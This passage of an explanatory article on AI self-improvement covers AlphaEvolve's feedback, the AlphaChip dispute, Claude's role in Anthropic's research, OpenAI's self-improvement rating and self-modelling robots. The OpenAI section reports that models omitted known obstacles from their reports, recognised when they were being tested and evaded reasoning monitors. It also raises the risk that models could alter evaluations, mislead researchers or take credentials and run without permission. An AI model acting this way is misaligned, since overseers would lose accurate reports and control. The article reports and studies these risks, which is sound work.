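All these figures come from Google, and nobody outside the company can repeat the measurements, though outsiders can check some of AlphaEvolve's mathematics. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported scores on five of nine benchmarks. That result supports the method but doesn't show how much capacity the scheduling rule recovers.

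### Results since 2025

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) described AlphaEvolve as a core part of Google's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing the next TPUs. The system had taken two days, instead of months, to find better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, a small store of frequently used data. It also cut by 20% the extra data that Spanner, Google's large database system, writes to storage, and suggested compiler changes that shrank software by nearly 9%.

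In the update, Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, comments on a "counterintuitive" circuit that went into the next generation of TPUs, but he gives no figures for power, area or speed. The update also gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so the 1% reduction reported in 2025 is still the best basis for estimating the feedback.

Klarna, a payments company, used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. This shows that gains far above 1% are possible, at least where engineers have not spent years on the code. Google offered AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers in December 2025 and to all of them in July 2026, according to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), whose post Google later updated.

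### How much a 1% saving feeds back

Novikov and colleagues call the gains to AlphaEvolve's own foundations moderate, and say that it takes months for them to reach the next version. The size of the feedback depends on three things that they do not report, so an estimate has to assume them:

- Google spends the saved time on more training, so that 1% less time becomes 1% more training.
- Each doubling of training makes AlphaEvolve 20% better, meaning that the savings it finds are 20% larger. Language models tend to improve by fairly steady steps as training doubles, but the 20% is a guess.
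- Without any feedback, the next AlphaEvolve would find another saving of 1%.

An extra 1% of training is log₂(1.01), or about 0.0144, of a doubling. The next AlphaEvolve is therefore better by a factor of

1.2^0.0144 ≈ 1.0026,

or about a quarter of 1%. It shortens training by 1.0026% instead of 1%. The first saving has caused an extra 0.0026 percentage points, which gives a feedback ratio r of 0.0026.

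If AlphaEvolve found a new saving in each of ten rounds, Google would get 10.6% more training with this feedback and 10.5% without it, so nearly all the progress would come from repeating the search. Ordinary growth in spending would also have a much larger effect, since a laboratory that quadruples its training every year adds 1% in less than three days.

Changing one assumption at a time gives:

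| Changed assumption | Next saving | r |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.003% | 0.003 |
| Google uses only half of the saved time for training | 1.001% | 0.001 |
| Each doubling of training makes AlphaEvolve twice as good | 1.010% | 0.010 |
| The next saving has to come from the same kernel | 0.82% | 0.002 |

The result depends most on the assumption about what savings are left to find. After the first improvement, the kernel takes up less of the training time, so making it another 23% faster would save only about 0.82%. The drop from the first saving is about 70 times larger than the gain from feedback. AlphaEvolve can look for savings elsewhere, but if they are smaller than the last one, the feedback is too weak to make up the difference.

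The relation between training and ability is the hardest of the three to estimate, because nobody has published a measurement of it for AlphaEvolve. But even a large error in that estimate would not change the conclusion, because for r to reach 1, an extra 1% of training would have to double the savings that AlphaEvolve finds.

Managers could have more effect than the kernel did by giving Gemini's training the computing capacity that the scheduling rule recovered. The rule recovered 0.7% of Google's capacity, most of which presumably serves other purposes. If Gemini's training used a tenth of Google's capacity and received everything the rule recovered, the computing available for training would grow by 7%. Under the same 20% assumption, the next AlphaEvolve would then be about 1.8% better. Novikov and colleagues do not report where the recovered capacity went.

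The estimate also leaves out routes that do not depend on extra computing. For example, Google could train the next Gemini on AlphaEvolve's best results, so that the model learns to produce similar ones without a long search. Novikov and colleagues thought this would probably improve the next AlphaEvolve too, but had not tried it.

AlphaEvolve could also help improve Gemini by saving engineers' time. Novikov and colleagues report that tuning the kernel took days instead of several months, while the announcement gives the earlier time as weeks. Either way, the engineers could spend the time saved on other improvements to Gemini, which might be worth far more than 1% of a training run. They would need some of that time to write scoring functions, though, and neither account measures what they did with the rest.

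### AlphaChip and the dispute over it

Google had tried to use AI to improve its own chips well before AlphaEvolve. Its researchers first described AlphaChip in 2020 and published it in *Nature* in 2021. AlphaChip arranges the large components of a chip, such as blocks of memory. A good arrangement keeps the wires short and avoids crowding too many into one place.

AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from a reward. The network places a chip's components one at a time, and the reward depends on estimates of wire length and crowding, because working out the full wiring for every attempt would take too long. Before it starts on a new design, the network practises on older ones, and this pre-training is central to the method. *That Chip Has Sailed*, a 2024 paper by the Google researchers Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, gives an example from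 an open-source processor called Ariane. Without pre-training, the network took 48 hours to approach the quality that a pre-trained one reached in six.

Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* reports that the *Nature* paper claimed the method saved thousands of hours of human work on each TPU generation. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* calls the layouts in three TPU generations "superhuman". Goldie and colleagues count 10 AlphaChip layouts in the first of these generations, 15 in the second and 25 in the third.

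Other chip designers doubted that AlphaChip was better than existing tools. In 2023 Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and tested it on public designs. The rebuilt method did not perform as the *Nature* paper had claimed, Communications of the ACM reported that March. Igor Markov, a specialist in chip-design software, alleged selective reporting and other poor research practices in the paper.

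Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct and argue that the San Diego group had not tested their method:

| | *Nature* paper | San Diego test, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 48 hours, on 20 chip blocks | None |
| Programs collecting experience | 512 | 26 |
| Graphics chips | 16 | 8 |
| Manufacturing process | Below 7 nanometres | 45 and 12 nanometres |

Goldie and colleagues add that the group stopped training too early on several designs. They also object that Markov did not disclose in his article that he had helped write one of the papers it reviewed, or that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. *Nature* investigated the complaints and in 2024 published an addendum with more detail about the method. Goldie and colleagues see the addendum as a vindication, but Markov told Communications of the ACM that it did not address the main concerns.

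The lack of pre-training was a serious flaw in the 2023 test. The San Diego group later added pre-training and more computing power, and dropped the designs for the oldest manufacturing process. Their version of AlphaChip still produced longer wiring than a commercial tool on all three designs they compared, by 15% on Ariane, 44% on BlackParrot and 9% on MemPool. That makes it harder to blame the earlier result on missing pre-training, although these were again public designs rather than TPUs.

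Google's best evidence for AlphaChip is a blind comparison from May 2020. Engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing which method had produced each one, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool 13 times, lost 4 times and tied 3 times. Against another, it won 15 times, lost once and tied 4 times. The comparison was carefully designed, but the blocks are secret, and Goldie and colleagues say software licences prevent them from publishing it in full.

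Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told Communications of the ACM that outsiders could not disprove Google's claims, but that Google could have published results on public benchmarks. This seems the fairest objection. Google's use of the layouts is good evidence that they work, since it would be unlikely to make a costly chip worse just to defend a research paper, but it does not show that another tool would have done worse.

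Even if Google is right about the layouts, AlphaChip's feedback ratio is unknown. Nobody has published how much faster a TPU runs with an AlphaChip layout than with the best alternative, so there is no equivalent of AlphaEvolve's 1% to start from. AlphaChip improves with practice, and each new chip gives it more blocks to practise on. But engineers would have designed those blocks anyway, so this improvement does not depend on how good its earlier layouts were.

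## AI models that help build their successors

AlphaEvolve and AlphaChip each work on a single component that engineers chose. Companies that build language models now also use those models for ordinary research work, from writing training software to finding out why an experiment failed. This work produces a new model, which replaces the old one as the assistant. The self-editing coding agents could not do this, because their model stayed the same.

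Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures. In November 2026, OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, released its first model rated "High" for AI self-improvement.

### The steps from one model to the next

To build a better model, researchers repeat a cycle of five steps. They choose a question, such as whether more worked solutions in the training data would make the model better at maths. They write the code for an experiment, run it on a small model and read the results. Then they decide whether the change should go into the next large training run.

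Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how much of this Claude does:

| Step | Claude's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Proposes experiments | Set the goal and pick which ideas to pursue |
| Writing code | Writes most of it | Direct and review the work |
| Running experiments | Matches or beats skilled people if the experiment is well specified | Decide what counts as success |
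| Reading results | Finds faults and suggests next steps | Decide which results to trust |
| Deciding what to train | No independent role reported | Decide |

Anthropic compares the growing role of AI models in building their successors to a career. New employees carry out tasks that others specify, experienced ones are given a goal and work out the method, and the most senior decide which problems are worth solving. Claude can now often work out how to reach a given goal, but it is still much weaker at choosing which problems to solve.

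People make the final checks, with some help from Claude. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they go in. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat website. Engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer can catch some mistakes that people don't. But it is closely related to the model that writes most of the code, and the two may miss the same mistakes.

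### How much of the work Claude does

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic accepted into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code.

Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's earlier post *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* doubted that AI had reached 90% at the time. The 80% figure is more conservative because it covers only lines merged for production use. It may be slightly low, since Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. It also counts every line equally, whether the line fixes a training run or changes the colour of a button.

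The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the increase is almost certainly larger than the real gain in productivity, because it doesn't account for the quality of the code.

In March 2026 the company also asked 130 employees in its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and such estimates can be far off. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Both the models and the developers' experience with them have improved since then.

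Claude has also become better at finishing difficult work. Its success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks reached 76% in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months before. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when Anthropic would normally expect two or three days. The success rate is less certain than this example because another Claude model judges which sessions succeeded and the mix of tasks changes over time.

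Anthropic added a broader measure in September 2026, when it estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research work in August. Anthropic's own models made these ratings as well. Whether Claude "led" a piece of work is much more a matter of opinion than who wrote a line of code.

### Tests of Claude as a researcher

Anthropic gives each model it releases the same task, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

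Anthropic warns against expecting a similar speedup in real training, because the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. Companies have already spent years tuning the code they use for large models. When AlphaEvolve made one of Gemini's kernels 23% faster, for instance, total training time fell by only 1%.

The test is more useful for comparing models. It resembles a swap test, and the results are good evidence that Mythos Preview is much better than Opus 4 at speeding up training code. But they don't show how much earlier Claude models contributed to that improvement, because Anthropic's staff, data and computing power could all have changed between the two models. The results therefore don't give a value for the feedback ratio r.

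A second experiment gave Claude more freedom. In April 2026, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% matched the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% matched the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers had reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, and the computing cost about $18,000.

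The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Like some of the self-editing coding agents, these agents may have found methods that worked only on their test.

Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement. It found 129 moments in sessions where its researchers had worked with Claude on an open-ended problem and the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, decided whether the researcher or the AI had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

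The researcher had done badly at these moments, so the comparison favoured Claude. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, Claude's suggestion would be better about 42% of the time. A researcher could still gain a lot by asking Claude for a second opinion, but would have to recognise when to take its advice.

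### Why more code does not mean equally faster progress

AI can write most of a laboratory's code without speeding up its research very much. Suppose that one research cycle takes 20 working days, and that any code the AI writes takes no time at all:

| Step | Days without AI | AI writes 80% of the code | AI writes all the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Writing code | 8 | 1.6 | 0 |
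| Running experiments | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reading results | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Deciding what to train | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 13.6 | 12 |
| Speed compared with no AI | 1 | 1.47 | 1.67 |

With AI writing 80% of the code, the laboratory works about one and a half times as fast. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the laboratory could not reach twice its old speed, because the other steps would still take 12 days. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If people also need two extra days to check code they did not write, the middle column rises to 15.6 days and the speed falls to 1.28 times the original. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck of this kind.

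The example assumes that researchers do the same projects as before, only faster. Each project would need the same amount of code, so they would produce code 1.47 times as fast. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much, which means they must also be writing far more code for each project or taking on projects they would once have skipped. How much the research has sped up therefore depends on how useful the extra code is.

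At METR, Kwa (2026) estimated this with a standard formula from economics. Let β be the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before AI, and let M be the growth in their code output. If the rest of their work has not changed at all, their total research output grows by a factor of

U = M^β.

With β = 0.5 and M = 8, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. In this formula, extra code always increases U, but each further line adds less. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people thought reasonable when asked. If researchers had spent only 30% of their time on coding, the formula would give about 1.9.

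The formula also assumes a particular answer to how easily code can stand in for other research work, such as thinking or talking to colleagues. Economists measure this with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is higher when one thing can replace the other more easily. Kwa tried a range of values and asked what each would imply, given that code output had grown eightfold:

| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Growth in research output |
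|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 (the formula above) | 8.0 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

An eightfold rise in code output implies an enormous coding speedup if code is a poor substitute for other research work, because researchers will spend the time they save on something else. If code is a good substitute, they will spend most of the day coding, and a smaller speedup can explain the same rise. The effect on research is nearly the same whatever the value of σ, which measures how easily code substitutes for other work. This is partly luck, because the results for different values of σ agree best when code output has grown about 7.4 times, which is close to eight.

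The estimate is less reliable if the new code differs from the old. In METR's early trial, developers who were allowed to use AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task. The comparison included only ten developers, so the true figure could be from 1.2 to 2.6. If the 1.8 ratio also held at Anthropic, the eightfold increase would shrink to about 4.4. Kwa also considers the possibility that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. With both corrections, research output grows by a factor of 1.84 to 2.08.

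Some of the extra code may also be barely useful. Kwa's colleagues have used AI to build things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another. The formula accounts for this only if researchers stop asking for code once their time would be better spent elsewhere, but they may continue because generating code with AI can be fun. Kwa's best guess is that coding agents have made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though others at METR disagree. Because code is now so easy to produce, an eightfold increase in the amount written is fairly weak evidence of its value, so a figure below 2 seems quite possible.

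A laboratory's progress also depends on computing power, which does not grow when its researchers become more productive. Kwa cites a rough formula by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

speed of progress = (researchers' productivity)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

If researchers become 2.83 times as productive and computing power stays the same, progress becomes only 1.77 times as fast. To double the speed of progress, AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive.

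This would explain why Anthropic has made much more modest claims about its overall progress than about its code. In April 2026 the company wrote that AI's contribution was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its pace, and that AI was mainly speeding up engineering, with less effect on research judgement. In September it again found no sustained doubling due to AI.

The words "due to AI" matter because the computing power used for AI is also growing quickly. Kwa estimates that it triples each year, which in Greenblatt's formula would multiply the speed of progress by about 1.6 each year without any help from AI. A laboratory could therefore double its pace within two years even if its models contributed nothing extra.

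Even if AI permanently doubled the speed of progress, that would not mean that r had reached 1, because progress could settle at the new speed. Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger than it is now to sustain itself.

### OpenAI's "High" rating

OpenAI tests its models for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It rates them against two thresholds, High and Critical, and reports the ratings in a system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's most capable released model, and GPT-6.2 Sol, meant for everyday work.

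GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that is above the High threshold for self-improvement, while Sol remains below it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI stated in the card for the earlier GPT-5.6 models that none of them reached the threshold either. A version of GPT-6.2 that OpenAI added to ChatGPT on 23 November is also rated High.

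The Polish technology site Geekweek, in *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, describes the High level as the ability to give real help with research on the next generation of models and to speed it up. This is well short of recursive self-improvement. A model at this level might propose improvements to code, training or network design, but it still needs human supervision.

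The newsletter thezvi describes the five tests that OpenAI used:

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why a real OpenAI experiment failed, using its code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a faster kernel for an OpenAI chip that still gives the same output |
| NanoGPT | Shorten the time it takes to train a small language model to a set accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a trained model at a given task by training it further, with limited time and computing |
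| MLE-Bench Revised | Train a model on data from a competition and predict examples it has not seen |

The first two tests belong to what OpenAI calls the initial stage, and the other three to the secondary stage. The NanoGPT test resembles Anthropic's speed test but gives the model more freedom. The model only has to reach the set accuracy sooner, so it could change how the small network learns as well as how fast the code runs. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra's score on this test made a huge jump, although scores on other parts of the self-improvement assessment fell.

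All five tests begin with a problem that someone else has chosen, and each has a correct answer or a score. They cover the middle of the research cycle, from writing code to reading results, but not choosing the question or deciding what to train, so a model could do very well on them and still need a person to tell it what to work on. The newsletter's author thinks the tests are too few to give a clear picture alone, but good enough when combined with what OpenAI's staff see as they use the model.

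Once a model does this much of the research, its mistakes can affect the next model. One danger in OpenAI's analysis is that a model could change the results of an evaluation, produce unsuitable training data or mislead researchers about an experiment. The work might look ordinary and cause no immediate harm. But if it got past automatic checks and human reviewers, OpenAI could rely on false results when it trained the next model or decided how to keep it safe. Another danger is that research agents could obtain passwords or model weights and run without permission.

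Other results in the card make these dangers harder to dismiss. Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Lenat discovered what the rule H59 was doing by watching it, which OpenAI's researchers would find harder with a model that behaves differently under observation. According to the newsletter, monitors that see both a model's reasoning and its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

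### Research without a fixed goal

Most of these figures come from companies that sell the models, and most of the tests have a clear measure of success. In July 2026, Peter Kirgis, Andrew Schwartz, Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton and other institutions published *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a study of how agents perform without such a measure.

Researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers, as written down by the papers' authors. The agents could use the web but could not look up the answers there. Each agent had six days to do the research and write its own paper. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on the same questions as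 a real study.

Both authors rejected the agents' papers. The scores were 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The reviewers complained of weak experiments, unsupported conclusions and writing so hedged that it was hard to tell what the agents had found.

The agents had no trouble reading the literature, setting up the computers, running hundreds of experiments and producing finished papers without help. Their judgement was much worse than their practical work. They proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them because of tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day, and neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after that.

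More money would probably not have helped, since neither agent spent even half of its $3,000 budget for using the model. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline.

Better criticism might not have helped much either, because the agents often didn't act on the criticism they got. They had several AI tools for reviewing their drafts, which found many of the faults that the human reviewers later pointed out. The agents mostly responded by adding warnings to their existing results instead of running better experiments. When the tools disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one.

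Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. A separate run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra gave similar results, so the failure was probably not limited to Claude. But both companies have since released stronger models, and nobody has published a shadow evaluation of those yet.

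A newer test of research judgement gives more favourable results. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports on TasteVal, a P-Zero Research benchmark of eight tasks from real AI development, such as preparing training data and fine-tuning models. The benchmark compared models with 24 experts from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia, with at least two per task. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the experts, at about a thirtieth of their average cost per attempt. By the benchmark's measure, models' skill at designing and interpreting experiments has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

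Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave this result as one reason he now thinks full recursive self-improvement is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. TasteVal suggests that the weaknesses of the July agents may not last long, at least when the problem is well defined. It does not test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving, the part of the work that Anthropic's staff still do.

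## Robots that model themselves and write their own controls

Some robots have a self-model, a simulation of their own body in which they can try out a movement before making it. This is useful because a bad movement may make a robot fall over or burn out a motor, and even harmless trials take time. A language model that helps to build its successor, by contrast, can repeat a failed experiment at little risk.

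### A robot that worked out its own shape

Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described an early example in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006). Their robot had four legs, eight motorised joints, a sensor for the angle of each joint and two sensors for the tilt of its body. Its software had a list of the robot's parts but no information about how they fitted together. It found out like this:

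1. The robot makes an arbitrary movement and records its sensor readings.
2. The software generates 15 candidate models of the body, each with the parts in a different arrangement, and adjusts them until their simulated readings come close to the real ones.
3. It searches for a new movement on which the candidates disagree most.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the software adjusts the models to fit all the readings so far. It then goes back to step 3.
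5. After 16 movements, the software takes the best model and uses it to search for a way of walking forward. Only then does the real robot try to walk.

To see why disagreement matters, suppose that three models predict how far the body will tilt after each of two movements:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement P | 5° | 6° | 5° | 1° |
| Movement Q | 2° | 11° | 20° | 18° |

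After movement P, all three models would probably still fit the readings. If the robot makes movement Q and tilts by 12°, model 2 is clearly the best of the three.

The cycle contains feedback, because better models lead to more informative movements, which improve the models again. Bongard and colleagues tested this by running the process with random movements, using the same number of movements and about the same amount of simulation. The version that chose its own movements found the right arrangement of parts more often. But this feedback can't go on for long, because there is only one correct arrangement, and once the model matches the body there is little left to learn.

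The robot also uses its self-model to evaluate gaits and choose which one to try. It didn't travel as far as the simulation predicted, but it did move forward, which it failed to do with random gaits.

The researchers then removed part of one leg. The robot repeated the cycle, arrived at a model with a shorter leg, and used that model to find a new gait that made up for the loss. Nobody had designed a gait for this injury. But the procedure for building and comparing models stayed the same, so the robot had not become any better at recovering from the next injury.

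### Choosing from thousands of stored gaits

A damaged robot doesn't have to identify what is broken if it can find a movement that still works. Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune, Danesh Tarapore and Jean-Baptiste Mouret applied this idea to a six-legged robot in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015).

Before the robot went into use, a program spent about two weeks searching for gaits in a simulation of the undamaged body. It sorted them by how much of the time each leg touched the ground, with five levels for each of the six legs, which gives 5⁶, or 15,625, possible types. The program kept the fastest gait it found of each type, much as AlphaEvolve's database keeps the best program of each kind. This produced a map of about 13,000 gaits with their predicted speeds.

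Damage makes many of these predictions wrong. The robot tries a promising gait, measures its speed and corrects the predictions for similar gaits. After one trial, and ignoring measurement noise, the correction is

new prediction = old prediction + k × (measured speed − predicted speed of the gait it tried),

where k is the similarity between the two gaits, from 0 to 1. Suppose gait A has a predicted speed of 0.32 metres per second but reaches only 0.05 because it relies on a broken leg. The error is −0.27:

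| Gait | Similarity to A | Old prediction | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

B looked better than C before the trial, but B probably relies on the same leg, so the robot tries C next. The full method combines the results of all trials so far and slightly favours gaits whose speed is uncertain. The robot stops once its best measured speed is at least 90% of the highest predicted speed remaining in the map.

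Trying all 13,000 gaits at five seconds each would take 18 hours. The robot usually found a working gait in less than two minutes, even after losing two legs. Almost all the effort had already gone into preparing the map, which makes sense for a machine that may have to recover quickly.

This robot changes much less of itself than Bongard's does. It only chooses among gaits that a program has already found, and it can't invent a new one if none of them suits the damage. Each trial helps it choose the next, but after another injury it has to start again from the map's original predictions.

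### Learning a self-model from video

Bongard's robot still needed a list of its parts. Hu, Lin and Lipson removed that requirement in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2025). A robot arm moved in front of an ordinary camera while a neural network learned to predict which points in space the arm would occupy for a given set of motor commands. Training compared these predictions with the arm's outline in the video, so nobody had to label the images or describe the joints.

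The arm could then plan movements inside the learned simulation. Damage appeared as a difference between the predicted and visible shapes, and the robot could use some further video to update its model and carry on.

This makes self-modelling much easier to apply to a new machine. It may also make a second change to the body easier to learn than the first, since a bent arm is still mostly the same arm and the network can start from the old model. But the network's design and training method stay fixed, so although the robot learns about its body, it doesn't learn how to learn faster.

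### Software that an AI writes for a robot

Self-models are good at one narrow task, whereas a language model that can program may change almost any part of a robot's software. But that model usually runs on a distant computer and isn't part of the robot in the ordinary sense.

Peter Burke, an engineer at the University of California, Irvine, had AI models write a complete control station for a drone and described the work in *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025). The program runs on a small computer aboard the drone and provides a web page with a map, flight data and mission planning. Burke wrote none of its roughly 10,000 lines of code, but he spent about 100 hours writing prompts, testing the results and passing errors back to the models. He estimates that an earlier station written by people took about 20 times as much work.

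The project did less than its title suggests. The new program sent instructions to a conventional autopilot, which still kept the drone stable. The drone's flights did not improve the models that wrote the code either, so the feedback ratio was zero.

Hobby projects divide the work in a similar way. In *Getting out of the way*, Bercik (2026) describes connecting a $415 robot arm to an old Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, running on GPT-6 Astra, installed the control software. Much of its work went into code that cuts the power when a motor is overloaded. Bercik, who had never worked with robots, supplied the hardware and the goal.

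Cuarto Poder's *Dan cuerpo a Openclaw* describes people who spent several hours trying to set up a robot arm themselves and nearly ruined its motors with the wrong settings. OpenClaw and Codex then helped them configure the connections, calibrate the joints and write a program that closed the gripper when it detected a red ball. OpenClaw also guided them through training a separate model to control the arm and checked that model's error rate after each round.

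Anthropic has tried to take people out of the programming. In an earlier experiment, teams of its employees had to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. In the new version, Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone on the programming tasks, which included reading the dog's sensors, tracking its path and detecting the ball. The company left out the steps that needed a hand-held controller, and a researcher checked that the control program Claude wrote worked. The experiment measures whether a model can do a robotics engineer's job, but people wrote the list of steps.

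A language model's success at controlling a robot also depends on the functions it can call. Researchers asked models to write control code for seven tasks, ranging from lifting a cube to tasks that require two arms. The models did badly when they had to start from the lowest-level commands, according to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks*. Automatic debugging, several attempts in parallel and a growing collection of reusable functions recovered much of the lost performance.

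### Robocurve's trials with real arms

Those building blocks don't have to come from people. Robocurve, a start-up that measures how well AI models control robots, provided good evidence of this in November 2026. According to its Y Combinator profile, the company uses real robots because models that do well in simulation can do much worse outside it.

Robocurve gave GPT-6.2 Astra control of real robot arms. Astra scored 66% through one scaffold and 97% over 120 trials through Codex, where it could write its own movement commands. Codex differs from the first scaffold in other ways too, so this comparison alone doesn't show that writing its own commands raised Astra's score.

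A follow-up came closer to isolating them. Robocurve added tools developed through Codex to the original controls, as Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports. They let Astra do two things:

- Set the speed of a movement. An arm can then cross empty space quickly and slow down near an object.
- Send several movements at once, without waiting for a new response from the model after each one.

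If a task takes 30 movements and the model needs 10 seconds to respond before each one, the arm spends five minutes waiting. If the model sends movements in groups of five, it responds only six times and the wait falls to one minute. But the arm may then carry on with an outdated plan if something slips partway through a group.

Robocurve asked the arms to stand three bottles upright, with the same limit on calls to the model in both versions:

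| | Original controls | With the new tools |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| AI cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, even with only ten attempts. If both versions were equally reliable, all five failures would occur with the original controls only about one time in 60. Counting the failed attempts, a success cost about $329 with the original controls, roughly 26 times as much as with the new tools. These costs cover AI processing during the attempts but not the work of creating the tools.

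Anthropic similarly found, in its own tests on several kinds of robot, that the body and the control interface affected the score as much as the model did. Engineers may therefore improve a robot as much by giving it new commands as by giving it a new model. Laurente-Ticong recommends trying new commands first, without changing the robot's safety limits.

Astra's case counts as self-improvement of the scaffold, although people still chose the bottle task, judged the results and moved the tools to the other scaffold.

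It is much less clear that the new commands helped Astra write better ones. The commands move an arm and contain no method for inventing new ones. They could help indirectly, because $164 now pays for almost 13 attempts instead of one. More practice could reveal more faults to fix. Nobody has reported a swap test to check this.

### Dedicated robot models are still much faster

The usual alternative to a language model is a smaller network trained on recordings of robots, which turns camera images directly into movements. Nvidia compared the two approaches in simulation, using the older GPT-6 Astra without any extra training on robot data. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) gives the results:

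| Controller | Success rate | AI cost per success | Time for each decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra in a continuous Codex session | 74.8% | $36.40 | |
| Astra giving commands directly | 66.3% | $1.96 | 18.56 seconds |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy (dedicated) | 36.8% | | Milliseconds |
| π0.5 (dedicated) | 28.0% | | Milliseconds |

The best dedicated model on the same leaderboard scored 51.0%, though Nvidia did not run that model itself. Astra succeeds far more often, but it takes 18 seconds to decide on each movement, which is too slow to catch a falling cup. It is also too large to run on board, so the robot would stop if it lost its internet connection. In Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, said that Astra was "not very useful" for controlling robots at present, although its ability had shocked people in the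 field.

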